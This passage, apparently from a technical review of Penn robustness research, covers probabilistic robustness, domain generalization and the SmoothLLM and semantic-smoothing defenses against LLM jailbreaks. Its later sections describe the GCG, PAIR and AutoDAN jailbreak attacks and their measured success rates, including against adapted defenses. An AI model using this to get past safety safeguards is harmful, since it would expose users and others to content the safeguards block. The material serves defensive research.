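| CVaR | 89.91 | 92.56 | 83.2 | 0.0 | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 98.01 | 82.2 | 46.3 | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 98.14 | 85.9 | 44.8 | 27 |
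| AT-PR | 86.35 | 98.24 | 84.8 | 44.0 | 160 |

The PGD-trained network drops from near the top to last place, behind ordinary training, when all images are counted. The best method adds uniform noise to the training images and takes no longer than ordinary training. CVaR does worse than uniform noise on every measure in the table except AutoAttack accuracy, where both score zero. It also takes twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues had described it as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training.

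The other two methods in the table, KL-PGD and AT-PR, are more balanced. Both keep most of the protection against AutoAttack, and their ProbAcc is close to or slightly above that of ordinary training. KL-PGD looks for the perturbations that change the network's output the most, as TRADES does, and then trains on them with cross-entropy. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it. Removing wide regions of errors should reduce the share of harmful perturbations faster than removing narrow ones.

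Adversarial training works better when the test noise is much stronger than in training. With uniform noise of up to 0.12, the PGD-trained network keeps 94.85% of its correct predictions on average, and the network trained on uniform noise keeps 70.48%. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives 79.5% and 66.4%. A network trained on Gaussian noise matches the PGD-trained network in this test, at 79.6%. But when the test noise is Gaussian with the same nominal scale, the PGD-trained network reaches 76.7% and the Gaussian-trained network 65.8%.

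Methods based on random noise also generalize better. At a radius of 0.03, the average share of correct predictions that stay correct under the noise is 11.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the PGD-trained network. The gap is 4.8 points for uniform noise and 3.9 for CVaR.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) combines adversarial perturbations with a probabilistic goal. It uses a version of the Langevin sampling in DALE to find perturbations that stay close to the image and have a high loss, then gives the most extreme examples less weight. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and at the paper's largest noise scale, 0.2, the method scores 80.62% for probabilistic robustness, compared with 77.03% for PGD training. On CIFAR-100, the scores are 59.78% and 46.90%. Clean accuracy is about the same in both cases. Worst-case robustness is again lower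 than with PGD training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a PGD attack is 32.53% instead of 45.80%.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir give a lower bound on probabilistic robustness in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions. Most of the terms in the divergence cancel, which leaves a simpler bound. Every misclassified perturbation has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, so the share of misclassified perturbations is at most the average loss under random noise divided by ln 2. Minimizing this average loss improves the bound. They also prove that, with enough samples for each image, their weighted gradient converges to the gradient of the average loss, so in the limit their method is ordinary training with Gaussian noise.

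The practical version uses one perturbation per image and weights proportional to exp(−βℓ), with a suggested β of 0.001. An example with a loss of 5 then gets 99.5% of the weight of an example with no loss, so the weighting hardly changes anything. Yet removing it lowers a larger network's score on CIFAR-100 from 67.12% to 63.98%, while the ResNet-18 score stays almost unchanged. Differences between training runs could explain the drop. The comparison includes seven other robust training methods but not plain training with Gaussian noise, which is the limit of the method according to the theory and did well in *PRBench*.

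## Does the theory extend to changes larger than small perturbations?

Snow on a street sign, or a different stain on a tissue sample, changes pixels by far more than 8/255. A norm ball large enough to contain such changes would also contain pictures of something else. Between 2020 and 2022 the Penn group kept its formulations but replaced the norm ball, first with the outputs of a learned image generator and then with environments, such as hospitals.

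### Training against a generator of weather and light

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replace x + δ with G(x, δ), a function that redraws the image x under different conditions. The training problem becomes

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(G(x, δ)), y) ]

If G(x, δ) = x + δ, this is ordinary adversarial training. For rotations, G is a known formula and δ is the angle. No formula is known for adding snow, so G has to be learned from two sets of photographs, one with snow and one without. The photographs need no labels and needn't show the same scenes. G uses an existing architecture called MUNIT, which separates an image's content from a short code for its conditions, then rebuilds the image with a different code, δ. Because δ has only two to eight numbers, a harmful δ is much easier to find than a harmful pixel perturbation.

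The paper gives three training algorithms. MAT searches for the worst code by gradient ascent, as PGD does for pixels. MRT draws k random codes for each image and trains on the most harmful one. MDA also draws k random codes but trains on all of them.

As printed, however, MRT compares the total loss of the whole batch between draws, so it keeps the worst batch rather than the worst version of each image. If the losses are independent and roughly Gaussian, choosing the worst of ten draws for each image raises the average loss by about 1.5 standard deviations, while choosing the worst of ten batches of 100 images raises it by only 0.15. MRT is therefore close to random augmentation, and its results are close to MDA's. MAT, the only one of the three that really searches for the worst case, came first on three of seven shifts in one comparison and was well behind on three others.

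In that comparison, which covered house numbers and street signs, MRT and MDA beat plain training on all seven shifts, by 8 to 40 points, and MAT beat it on six. On the shift from dark to bright house numbers, MRT raised accuracy from 30.5% to 70.9%. Another test used street signs with five levels of bad weather. The generator was trained on unlabelled images from levels 0 and 2, and the classifier was tested on level 5, which for snow meant a full blizzard. MRT scored 70.7% on snow and 70.1% on haze, compared with 60.9% and 47.5% for plain training, even though plain training also used labels for the level 2 images.

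On 50 classes of ImageNet with artificial corruptions, MDA raised accuracy from 26.9% to 53.0% for brightness and from 16.3% to 36.0% for frost. The paper compares MDA with AugMix, a general augmentation method, but AugMix scored 1.1% or less on three of the five corruptions. Guessing among 50 classes would give 2%, so something probably went wrong with that baseline. On fog, where AugMix worked, it beat MDA 29.1% to 24.6%.

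No theorem connects the training problem to accuracy in real snow, and Robey and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a learned generator reflects natural conditions. They saved copies of one generator at several points in its training and used each to train a classifier. The earliest copy produced noise and didn't help, but the classifiers improved as the generator did. A good generator can also be reused on other data. One trained to change the brightness of German street signs raised accuracy on a different collection of signs from 47.6% to 73.0%. In every case, someone had to know which kind of change to expect and have pictures of it.

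### Requiring the same prediction in every hospital

Often the coming change is unknown, but the training data come from several sources that differ in similar ways. Researchers call each source a domain, and the task of doing well in a new one domain generalization. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, start from the worst case:

min over f of max over all domains e of R_e(f)

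Here R_e(f) is the expected loss of classifier f in domain e. The maximum includes domains that supplied no data, so the problem is unsolvable without further assumptions. The paper makes two:

- Every domain shows the same underlying examples through a transformation, so that an image x appears in domain e as G(x, e).
- The transformation doesn't affect the label. A different stain changes the colour of a cell but not whether it is cancerous.

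A classifier whose predictions never change under G has the same loss in every domain, so for such classifiers the maximum drops out. Exact invariance is hard to enforce, so the method allows a small average change b:

minimize E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] subject to E[ d(f(x), f(G(x, e))) ] ≤ b for every domain e

The distance d is the KL divergence between the two predictions. G is again a MUNIT model, now trained on images from the training domains. The algorithm, MBDG, redraws each training image with a random code and adjusts the weight on the constraint by dual ascent.

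The guarantee bounds the duality gap, as in constrained learning. It adds a term proportional to b to the approximation and sampling errors, because the method relaxes exact invariance.

None of these terms depends on which domains supplied the training data. If there is only one training domain and G leaves its images unchanged, every classifier meets the constraint, so the constraint has no effect on training, yet the bound is no larger. This is because the theorem compares optimal losses on the underlying examples and doesn't bound the loss in a new hospital. Bounding that loss would require G to produce the kind of change found there, and Robey and colleagues write that G can't be expected to capture the full range. G must also preserve the label, because a generator that erased small tumours while recolouring the tissue would train the classifier to ignore them.

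The table gives the percent accuracy in unseen domains. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects.

| Dataset | Plain training | Best other method in the paper | MBDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 73.3 | 62.1 | 94.8 |
| FMoW | 51.3 | 51.1 | 52.3 |
| ColoredMNIST | 36.7 | 40.7 | 68.5 |
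| PACS | 83.0 | 83.7 | 85.6 |

Camelyon17 is the best case for the method, because images from different hospitals differ mainly in colour and brightness, which the generator can learn to vary. Replacing the generator with standard augmentations, such as random colour changes, worked nearly as well.

ColoredMNIST breaks the second assumption. Its digits are red or green, and colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. The digit's shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time in all three. A network trained on the first two domains learns to use colour and scores 10% on the third. MBDG scores 63.5% there, because the generator redraws a red 5 as a green 5 and the constraint requires the same prediction for both. Replacing dual ascent with a fixed weight lowers that score to 27.2%.

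The competing methods' low scores depend partly on the experimental setup. IRM, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in every domain, scored 23.1% on the third domain in this comparison and 69.7% in a later comparison with different training and tuning. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) also attributes large drops on this dataset to different experimental settings.

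### Doing well in most environments

The third method applies the quantile from the previous section to environments. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that good average performance can hide failures in many domains, while preparing for the worst domain is too cautious. They propose to

minimize t subject to P[ R_e(f) ≤ t ] ≥ α

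where the probability is over environments e drawn from some distribution. At α = 0.9, the classifier must have a loss of at most t in 90% of environments. The guarantee rests on the assumption that training and future environments are independent draws from the same distribution.

Suppose a hospital network has tested three classifiers at ten hospitals, with these error rates in percent:

| Classifier | Errors at the ten hospitals | Average | 90% quantile | Worst |
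|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 40 | 9.4 | 9 | 40 |
| B | 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16 | 13.8 | 15 | 16 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 20, 25, 30 | 8.7 | 25 | 30 |

C has the best average and B has the best worst case. A has the best 90% quantile, which leaves out the tenth hospital. A's error rate at each of the other nine is at most 9%.

Ten hospitals are too few to support a 90% guarantee. If they are a random sample, A's error at an eleventh is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven, so the chance that it exceeds 9% is 2/11, or 18%. Choosing A because of its results at these ten hospitals makes the estimate even more optimistic. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of domains and the number of examples in each grow, and note that a tight bound needs many domains.

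The EQRM algorithm fits a smooth curve to the training losses and takes the quantile from that curve instead of using the raw quantile. The estimated distribution therefore extends beyond the worst observed loss. In one version the curve is a Gaussian, so the 90% quantile is the average plus 1.28 standard deviations. In the example this gives about 23 for A, 15.5 for B and 23 for C, so the choice changes from A to B. With few environments, smoothing can bring back the caution that the quantile was meant to avoid.

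As α approaches 1, the spread of losses between domains dominates, and EQRM favors a classifier with equal loss in all of them. This can shift a model's reliance from effects of the outcome to its causes. In a simulation with 1,000 domains and one feature of each kind, the effect predicted better but its noise varied between domains, and raising α moved the weight from the effect to the cause. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this happens in linear models if, among other conditions, the causal predictor has the same loss in every domain. On ColoredMNIST, EQRM reached 71.4% accuracy on the reversed domain, compared with 27.9% for plain training, but V-REx, an earlier method that also equalizes losses, reached 71.6%. Both methods needed a period of plain training first.

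The most suitable real test was iWildCam, where the task is to identify animal species in camera-trap pictures, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. With α = 0.9, the 90% quantile of the test loss fell from 2.73 to 1.81 and the average from 1.31 to 0.98. The match between training and test quantiles was loose, since α = 0.25 gave a worse 25% quantile than any larger α.

On OGB-MolPCBA, a collection of molecules with 44,930 training domains, plain training had the lowest average loss, 0.051 compared with 0.053 for EQRM at α = 0.99. EQRM reduced the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16 and the 90% quantile from 0.13 to 0.11. The published table can't support comparisons with two other methods, IRM and GroupDRO, because their quantiles are identical to the ones in the iWildCam table and IRM's average loss is lower than its smallest loss.

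Eastwood and colleagues concede that real domains are rarely independent draws, since hospitals share funders and suppliers. They suggest picking 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data and deploying the system in all US hospitals. This would make the independence assumption reasonable at the time of sampling, but it would not cover a scanner that comes onto the market a year later.

### Plain training as a rival

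The strongest challenge to this line of work is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which predates two of the three papers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven datasets to compare eight specialized methods with plain training on the pooled data, using the same architectures, augmentation and tuning effort for every method. None of the eight beat plain training by more than one point on average. They attribute the high baseline to larger networks, strong augmentation and careful tuning. They also stress that each method assumes its own kind of invariance, which nobody can test without data from the new domain.

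Robey and colleagues call MBDG's 85.6% on PACS the best known result, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already obtained 85.7% with plain training, choosing its settings on held-out images from the training domains. When they instead chose settings by leaving out one domain at a time, as the MBDG experiments did, plain training scored 83.3%, so a fair estimate of MBDG's gain is about two points.

EQRM averaged 64.1% on five of these datasets, compared with 63.3% for plain training and 64.6% for CORAL, an older method that matches feature statistics between domains. Eastwood and colleagues reply that averages don't show what their method improves. The objection is fair, but these datasets have only four to six domains each, too few to measure a quantile.

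The choice of network affects accuracy more than most of these methods do. In *Towards Unified and Effective Domain Generalization* (2023), plain training averages 63.0% on four datasets with a ResNet-18 and 79.7% with the newer ConvNeXt-B.

Gains remained small in 2025. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports beating the previous best result by 0.7 points on PACS and by 1.8 on TerraIncognita, another camera-trap dataset. In *What's in a Latent?* (2025), a method that uses the internal features of an image generator has the highest average across five datasets, 66.3%, of the methods compared. The same paper finds that ERM++, an improved recipe for plain training, adds 4.2 points on PACS and 3.7 on TerraIncognita.

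Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison for models that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialized methods offer only marginal gains, but their figures are more mixed. In diagnosing motor faults, the best method scored 78.2% and plain training 69.9%; in sentiment analysis, the lead was one point. The rankings also changed between tasks. One of the strongest methods for recognizing actions in kitchen videos came last on motor faults, below plain training. A network trained on the target domain itself scored 99.9% on motor faults, so even the best method left most of the gap between plain training and that score. Neither this benchmark nor the original one by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz includes the Penn methods.

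Pooling the data is provably not always the best strategy. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) shows that when the same input can have different labels in different domains, a classifier that is given the domain can do strictly better. MBDG's second assumption excludes this case.

Much of the field has moved to models pretrained on huge collections of web images. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) lists networks pretrained with CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, among the most widely used starting points. According to *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), newer methods for labelling every pixel of an image are mainly designed to preserve what a pretrained model has already learned, whereas older ones were designed to extract general features from the training domains. Pretraining also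 makes it less clear which domains count as unseen, because the web images probably included snow, sketches and cartoons.

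## How did the robustness theory shape SmoothLLM, and how well does that defense work?

The methods in the previous sections change how a network learns. Users of a commercial language model can't retrain it, and adversarial training at that scale is very expensive even for the model's owner. When the Penn group turned to jailbreaks in October 2023, it took an idea from image classification and chose a defense that changes only how one queries the model.

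### Randomized smoothing for images

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier g. To classify an image, g adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the image, runs f on them and returns the most common answer.

Suppose there are two classes and f gives the right one on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above 1/2. Then no perturbation δ can change the prediction of g as long as

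‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The proof has three steps.

1. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, because the noise is much longer than δ. On a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, its typical length is about 28.
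2. Among all classifiers that are right on a share p of the old cloud, find the one that does worst on the new cloud. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that it is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.
3. For that classifier, the share of correct answers falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. This stays above 1/2 exactly when δ is shorter than the radius above.

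The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone. Two earlier groups had proved smaller radii for the same method. The result is a kind of Lipschitz bound, since Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. This bound follows from the noise, so it doesn't have to be computed from the weights as in LipSDP.

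On ImageNet, smoothing gave 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At radius 3, these fell to 12% and 44%. Researchers estimate p from samples because they can't compute it exactly for a neural network, so the certificate holds with a chosen high probability.

### From noisy images to noisy prompts

The Penn defense was prompted by GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack published in 2023 by Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and others. GCG searches for a suffix, usually gibberish, that makes a model comply with a harmful request. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed that such suffixes often stop working after a few random character changes, and they based their defense on this.

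1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, change a share q of the characters at random. A "swap" replaces scattered characters, a "patch" replaces a consecutive block, and an "insert" adds new characters.
3. Send every copy to the model. A judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases or a second model, marks each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. Take the majority verdict.
5. Return an answer that agrees with the verdict.

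The defense alters the whole prompt, because it doesn't know where a suffix begins or whether there is one.

### The guarantee

Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of its characters change and succeeds if fewer do. They call this a simplifying assumption. The guarantee for swaps then follows in two steps.

The first step finds α, the chance that one altered copy is harmless. Let the prompt have m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and let the defense pick M = qm positions. The chance that exactly i of these positions lie in the suffix is

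C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The defense draws each replacement from an alphabet of 100 characters, so 1% of the replacements equal the original and change nothing. α is the chance of at least k real changes in the suffix.

For Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, including a 95-character suffix. With q = 10%, the defense picks 16 positions, about nine of them in the suffix. α is then 0.99 for k = 5, 0.78 for k = 8, and 0.39 for k = 10.

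(The published formula has C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i). For a ten-character prompt with a five-character suffix and two changes, its probabilities add up to 21/45 instead of 1. With the average lengths above, it would put α below 0.0001, so the high probabilities plotted in the paper must come from the correct formula. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, print the correct version.)

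The second step is the vote. The copies are independent, so the number of harmless ones follows a binomial distribution, and the defense succeeds if at least half are harmless:

P(success) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With α = 0.8 and N = 5, the chances of exactly three, four and five harmless copies are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the chance of a harmless majority is 0.942. With eleven copies, it rises to 0.988. But voting makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely, whether that outcome is harmless or harmful. If k is 10 instead of 8, so that α = 0.39, a single copy is harmless 39% of the time, but the majority of five is harmless only 30% of the time.

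This is a much weaker guarantee than the one for images. The image theorem covers every perturbation up to a certain length and needs only a quantity the defender can measure. The SmoothLLM formula depends on k, a property of the model and the suffix the attacker chooses, and the defender can't know k in advance.

The image proof doesn't carry over directly to text because it relies on overlap between the randomly altered copies of two inputs. If two prompts of equal length differ in all 95 suffix characters, and the defense changes 16 characters in each copy, no copy of one prompt can equal a copy of the other. Without some assumption about the model, its answers to copies of the first prompt then put no limit on its answers to copies of the second.

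### Measured attack success

On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, GCG succeeded against the undefended Vicuna model 98% of the time and against Llama 2 51% of the time. SmoothLLM, using swaps and more than six copies, reduced both rates to below 1%. For the main comparisons, Robey and colleagues tried several values of N and q and reported the best combination, which somewhat overstates how well the defense works.

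Another test used fixed settings, N = 10 and q = 5%, on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. PAIR, the Penn group's own attack, uses one language model to write and refine fluent prompts that attack another. The perplexity filter is a simple alternative defense that rejects statistically unlikely text. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack and defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
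|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defense | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG, perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR, no defense | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR, perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

SmoothLLM stops nearly all GCG attacks, but so does the filter, which needs no extra answers from the model. SmoothLLM works better than the filter against PAIR, although almost half of PAIR's attacks on Vicuna still succeed.

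It is less clear how brittle single suffixes are. Robey and colleagues report that changing 10% of a suffix's characters brings GCG's success rate below 1%. In another experiment with q = 10% and only two copies, attacks on Vicuna still succeeded 13.9% of the time under swaps and 39.8% under patches. With two copies, the defense fails only if both produce a jailbreak, so a single altered copy must have succeeded at least that often. Some of these successes may be false alarms, because a heavily altered prompt can make the model reply that the question is meaningless, and the judge used for GCG counts a reply with no refusal phrase as a jailbreak.

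### The cost in queries and ordinary answers

SmoothLLM generates N answers per prompt, while an undefended model generates one. Even with N = 10, this is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of queries that smoothing takes for images. Running time also grew more slowly than N. Vicuna took 3.7 seconds per prompt with N = 2 and 4.2 seconds with N = 10.

Robey and colleagues also point out that GCG uses about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, so the attacker does most of the computing. That comparison is incomplete because the attacker can reuse a suffix after finding it once, while the defender must run N queries for every prompt, including the harmless ones.

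The typing errors also make models less accurate on ordinary questions. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, 5% patches with 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%, and 5% swaps lowered it to 64.3%. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, Llama 2 fell from 33.8% to 25.6% with patches and 24.8% with swaps, which is no better than guessing. Robey and colleagues nevertheless describe the results on OpenBookQA and a third test, ToxiGen, as particularly close to the undefended ones. On ToxiGen, where models judge whether a statement is toxic, the undefended models scored 51.6% and 52.9%, already so close to chance that their accuracy could hardly fall.

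A variant of the defense avoids most of this damage by answering the original prompt unless the vote's verdict is "jailbreak". It also raises the threshold for that verdict, requiring every copy to be jailbroken. Robey and colleagues report that this variant follows instructions as well as the undefended model and stops attacks about as often as the basic version.

The rule as printed can't produce those results. It returns the answer to the original prompt when the verdict is "harmless". A brittle attack works on the original prompt but fails on the copies, so the verdict is "harmless" and the user receives the harmful answer. The reverse rule would make sense if the judge only checks for refusals. That rule would return the answer to the original prompt if the model answered all the copies, and a refusal otherwise.

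### Rewording instead of typing errors

The main weakness of character noise is that it works less well against fluent attacks. A GCG suffix depends on an exact string, whereas a PAIR prompt works through its meaning, for instance by wrapping the request in a story, which a few typing errors leave intact. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured attack success as more characters were changed, and found that it fell more slowly for PAIR than for GCG and leveled off at a higher rate.

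Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, therefore replace the typing errors with rewording. The team includes all four SmoothLLM researchers. The language model itself transforms each copy in one of seven ways: it corrects the spelling, changes the tense, substitutes synonyms, translates, summarizes, paraphrases or reformats the text. The voting step is unchanged. A small trained network selects the transformations for each prompt. It tends to select summarizing and reformatting for attacks, and mild changes such as spelling correction for ordinary requests.

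The table shows results on Vicuna, in percent, for 50 harmful requests, using attacks prepared against the undefended model. AutoDAN evolves hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. Erase-and-check, a defense from another group, checks parts of the prompt for harmful content. The last two columns show how often the model follows harmless instructions and how often a GPT-4 judge prefers its answers to those of an older model.

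| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0 | 46 | 56 | 18.7 | 58.7 |
| SmoothLLM, patches | 8 | 54 | 54 | 29.2 | 70.1 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 10 | 2 | 22.9 | 62.8 |
| Summaries only | 4 | 28 | 28 | 29.1 | 63.1 |
| Random choice of transformation | 8 | 44 | 44 | 30.7 | 68.2 |
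| Learned choice of transformation | 2 | 20 | 26 | 44.2 | 84.4 |

Semantic smoothing with the learned choice halves PAIR's success rate compared with SmoothLLM and keeps almost all of the model's usefulness. Much of the gain comes from learning the choice, since a random choice does little better than swaps against PAIR. Ji and colleagues trained the selecting network on GCG and PAIR attacks and on instructions from the same benchmark, though not on the same prompts. The training didn't include AutoDAN attacks, but the defense still cut their success rate to 26%.

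Many published defenses have proved weaker against attacks adapted to them, so low success rates for ready-made attacks are only provisional evidence of safety. When Ji and colleagues ran the attacks directly against the defended Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 34% of the time and AutoDAN 42%, compared with 76% and 90% without a defense. Against SmoothLLM with swaps, they succeeded 48% and 56% of the time. Robey and colleagues had tested SmoothLLM against a version of GCG adapted to it and found that version no stronger than ordinary GCG.

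Paraphrasing often turned a gibberish GCG suffix into a readable instruction, such as a request for a particular format or tone. To test whether these instructions reflected the suffix's effect on the model, Ji and colleagues showed people one of the model's answers and two such paraphrases, and asked which paraphrase had produced the answer. People chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some suffixes thus seem to carry meaning as well as exploiting an exact string, and a faithful paraphrase may preserve that meaning.

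### A probabilistic assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the k-unstable assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attack success didn't drop to zero at some number of changes, but fell roughly exponentially towards a small floor. For GCG with swaps on Llama 2, the fitted success rate after i changes is

0.292·exp(−0.376·i) + 0.013

They therefore assume only that an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. The lower bound on α becomes (1 − ε) times the probability that at least k characters change, and the binomial step stays the same. Setting ε = 0 recovers the original assumption about large changes. They call that assumption "overly conservative", but for large changes it implies more safety than the measurements support.

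In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organization wants the defense to succeed at least 95% of the time. It accepts ε = 0.05, and the fitted curve then gives k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, at least six changes fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies, although by their formula three are enough for a 98.6% success rate.

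The bigger problem is that ε, taken from the fitted curve, averages over many suffixes, while the formula needs an attack success rate for each one. Suppose 5% of the suffixes still work after every change and the rest always fail. The average attack success rate is 5%, and so is the defense's failure rate, however many copies vote. Treating α = 0.95 as the chance for every suffix would give a defense success rate above 99.999% with ten copies. Voting helps only when an attack's success varies randomly from copy to copy, and the fitted floor of 1.3% may partly consist of attacks that always work.

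Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fitted numbers may not transfer to other attacks or models, and that they studied only models with seven billion parameters. They also assume an attacker who can't adapt to the defense's random choices.

### Where smoothing stands in 2026

The newest method in this line combines both kinds of change. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) object that SmoothLLM gives the model garbled text unlike its training data, which makes its responses hard to predict. Their method disrupts each copy of the prompt with random changes to characters and words, repairs it with Ji and colleagues' transformations, and then queries the model. This follows denoised smoothing, which cleans each noisy copy of an image before classifying it. Robey and colleagues had suggested extending SmoothLLM this way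 in 2023. Lin and colleagues report better protection and more useful answers than earlier defenses.

The "guarantee" in the title again depends on α. By Hoeffding's inequality, a vote of N copies succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε now stands for the allowed failure rate of the whole vote, if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

For N = 10 and ε = 0.05, this requires α ≥ 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial formula requires only about 0.70. They also assume that α grows at least in proportion to the amount of disruption, and call the rate of growth a Lipschitz constant. The theory of Lipschitz bounds doesn't support this assumption, because a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on that rate and the assumption needs a lower limit.

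There is still no certificate for text like the one for images. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that take images and text, but describes finding a suitable distribution of "noisy prompts" as an open problem, since text has no direct counterpart to Gaussian noise. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes removing random parts of the prompt to address the same difficulty.

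The published success rates for SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing come from tests on models such as Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are trained differently and face different attacks.

### How much came from the Penn theory?

Robey and colleagues name randomized smoothing as their motivation in both the SmoothLLM paper and the corresponding chapter of Robey's dissertation. According to an appendix to the paper, smoothing for images protects a classifier from misclassification, usually by adding continuous noise, while SmoothLLM protects a text generator from jailbreaks by changing discrete characters. They name a method by Anton Xue, Rajeev Alur and Eric Wong as the closest earlier one. It drops random parts of an input to keep a model's explanations stable. Xue was also the first author of Chordal-LipSDP, so this earlier method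 came from Penn.

The main theory papers play a smaller part. The SmoothLLM paper cites the work on exact tradeoffs and on semi-infinite constraints as evidence that robustness tends to reduce accuracy, and it cites the work on weather and hospitals as examples of other failures. It doesn't cite *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, the Penn paper whose mathematics most resembles its own. The dissertation includes both that paper and SmoothLLM, but in separate parts. In slides for a Penn course, *Robustness in the age of LLMs*, Robey introduces jailbreaks after an overview of adversarial machine learning. This shows that Robey regards the two as one field, but not that one result led to the other.

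Professional ties suggest that the idea of smoothing came to SmoothLLM from outside Penn. Kolter co-wrote both the smoothing theorem and the GCG attack. Wong did his doctorate with Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and joined Penn in 2022, a year before co-writing SmoothLLM. Kolter and Wong both sat on Robey's dissertation committee.

SmoothLLM still overlaps mathematically with probabilistic robustness, since both methods sample perturbations and require most of them to be harmless. As the number of altered copies grows, SmoothLLM stops an attack if fewer than half of them cause a jailbreak, which is the condition for probabilistic robustness at the attacked prompt with tolerance ρ = 1/2.

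In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, the noise surrounds the unaltered image, and an attacker who then picks a bad perturbation nearly always succeeds. SmoothLLM adds noise after the attacker has altered the prompt, which gives the defense a chance against a deliberate attacker. That order comes from the literature on randomized smoothing. The Penn group contributed the finding that jailbreak suffixes are brittle, the vote over judged answers, and the formula that connects this brittleness to the vote.

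## Is constrained learning used to align language models?

Unlike SmoothLLM, which leaves the language model unchanged, alignment training changes the model so that it gives helpful answers and avoids harmful ones. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. If the score measures only helpfulness, nothing limits how harmful the model's answers may become as it learns to raise the score.

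Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, limit the harm with a constraint. The team includes Dobriban and Hassani. Each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r and a harm score h, both from learned models, and training solves

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β·KL(π, π₀) subject to E[ h(x, y) ] ≤ c

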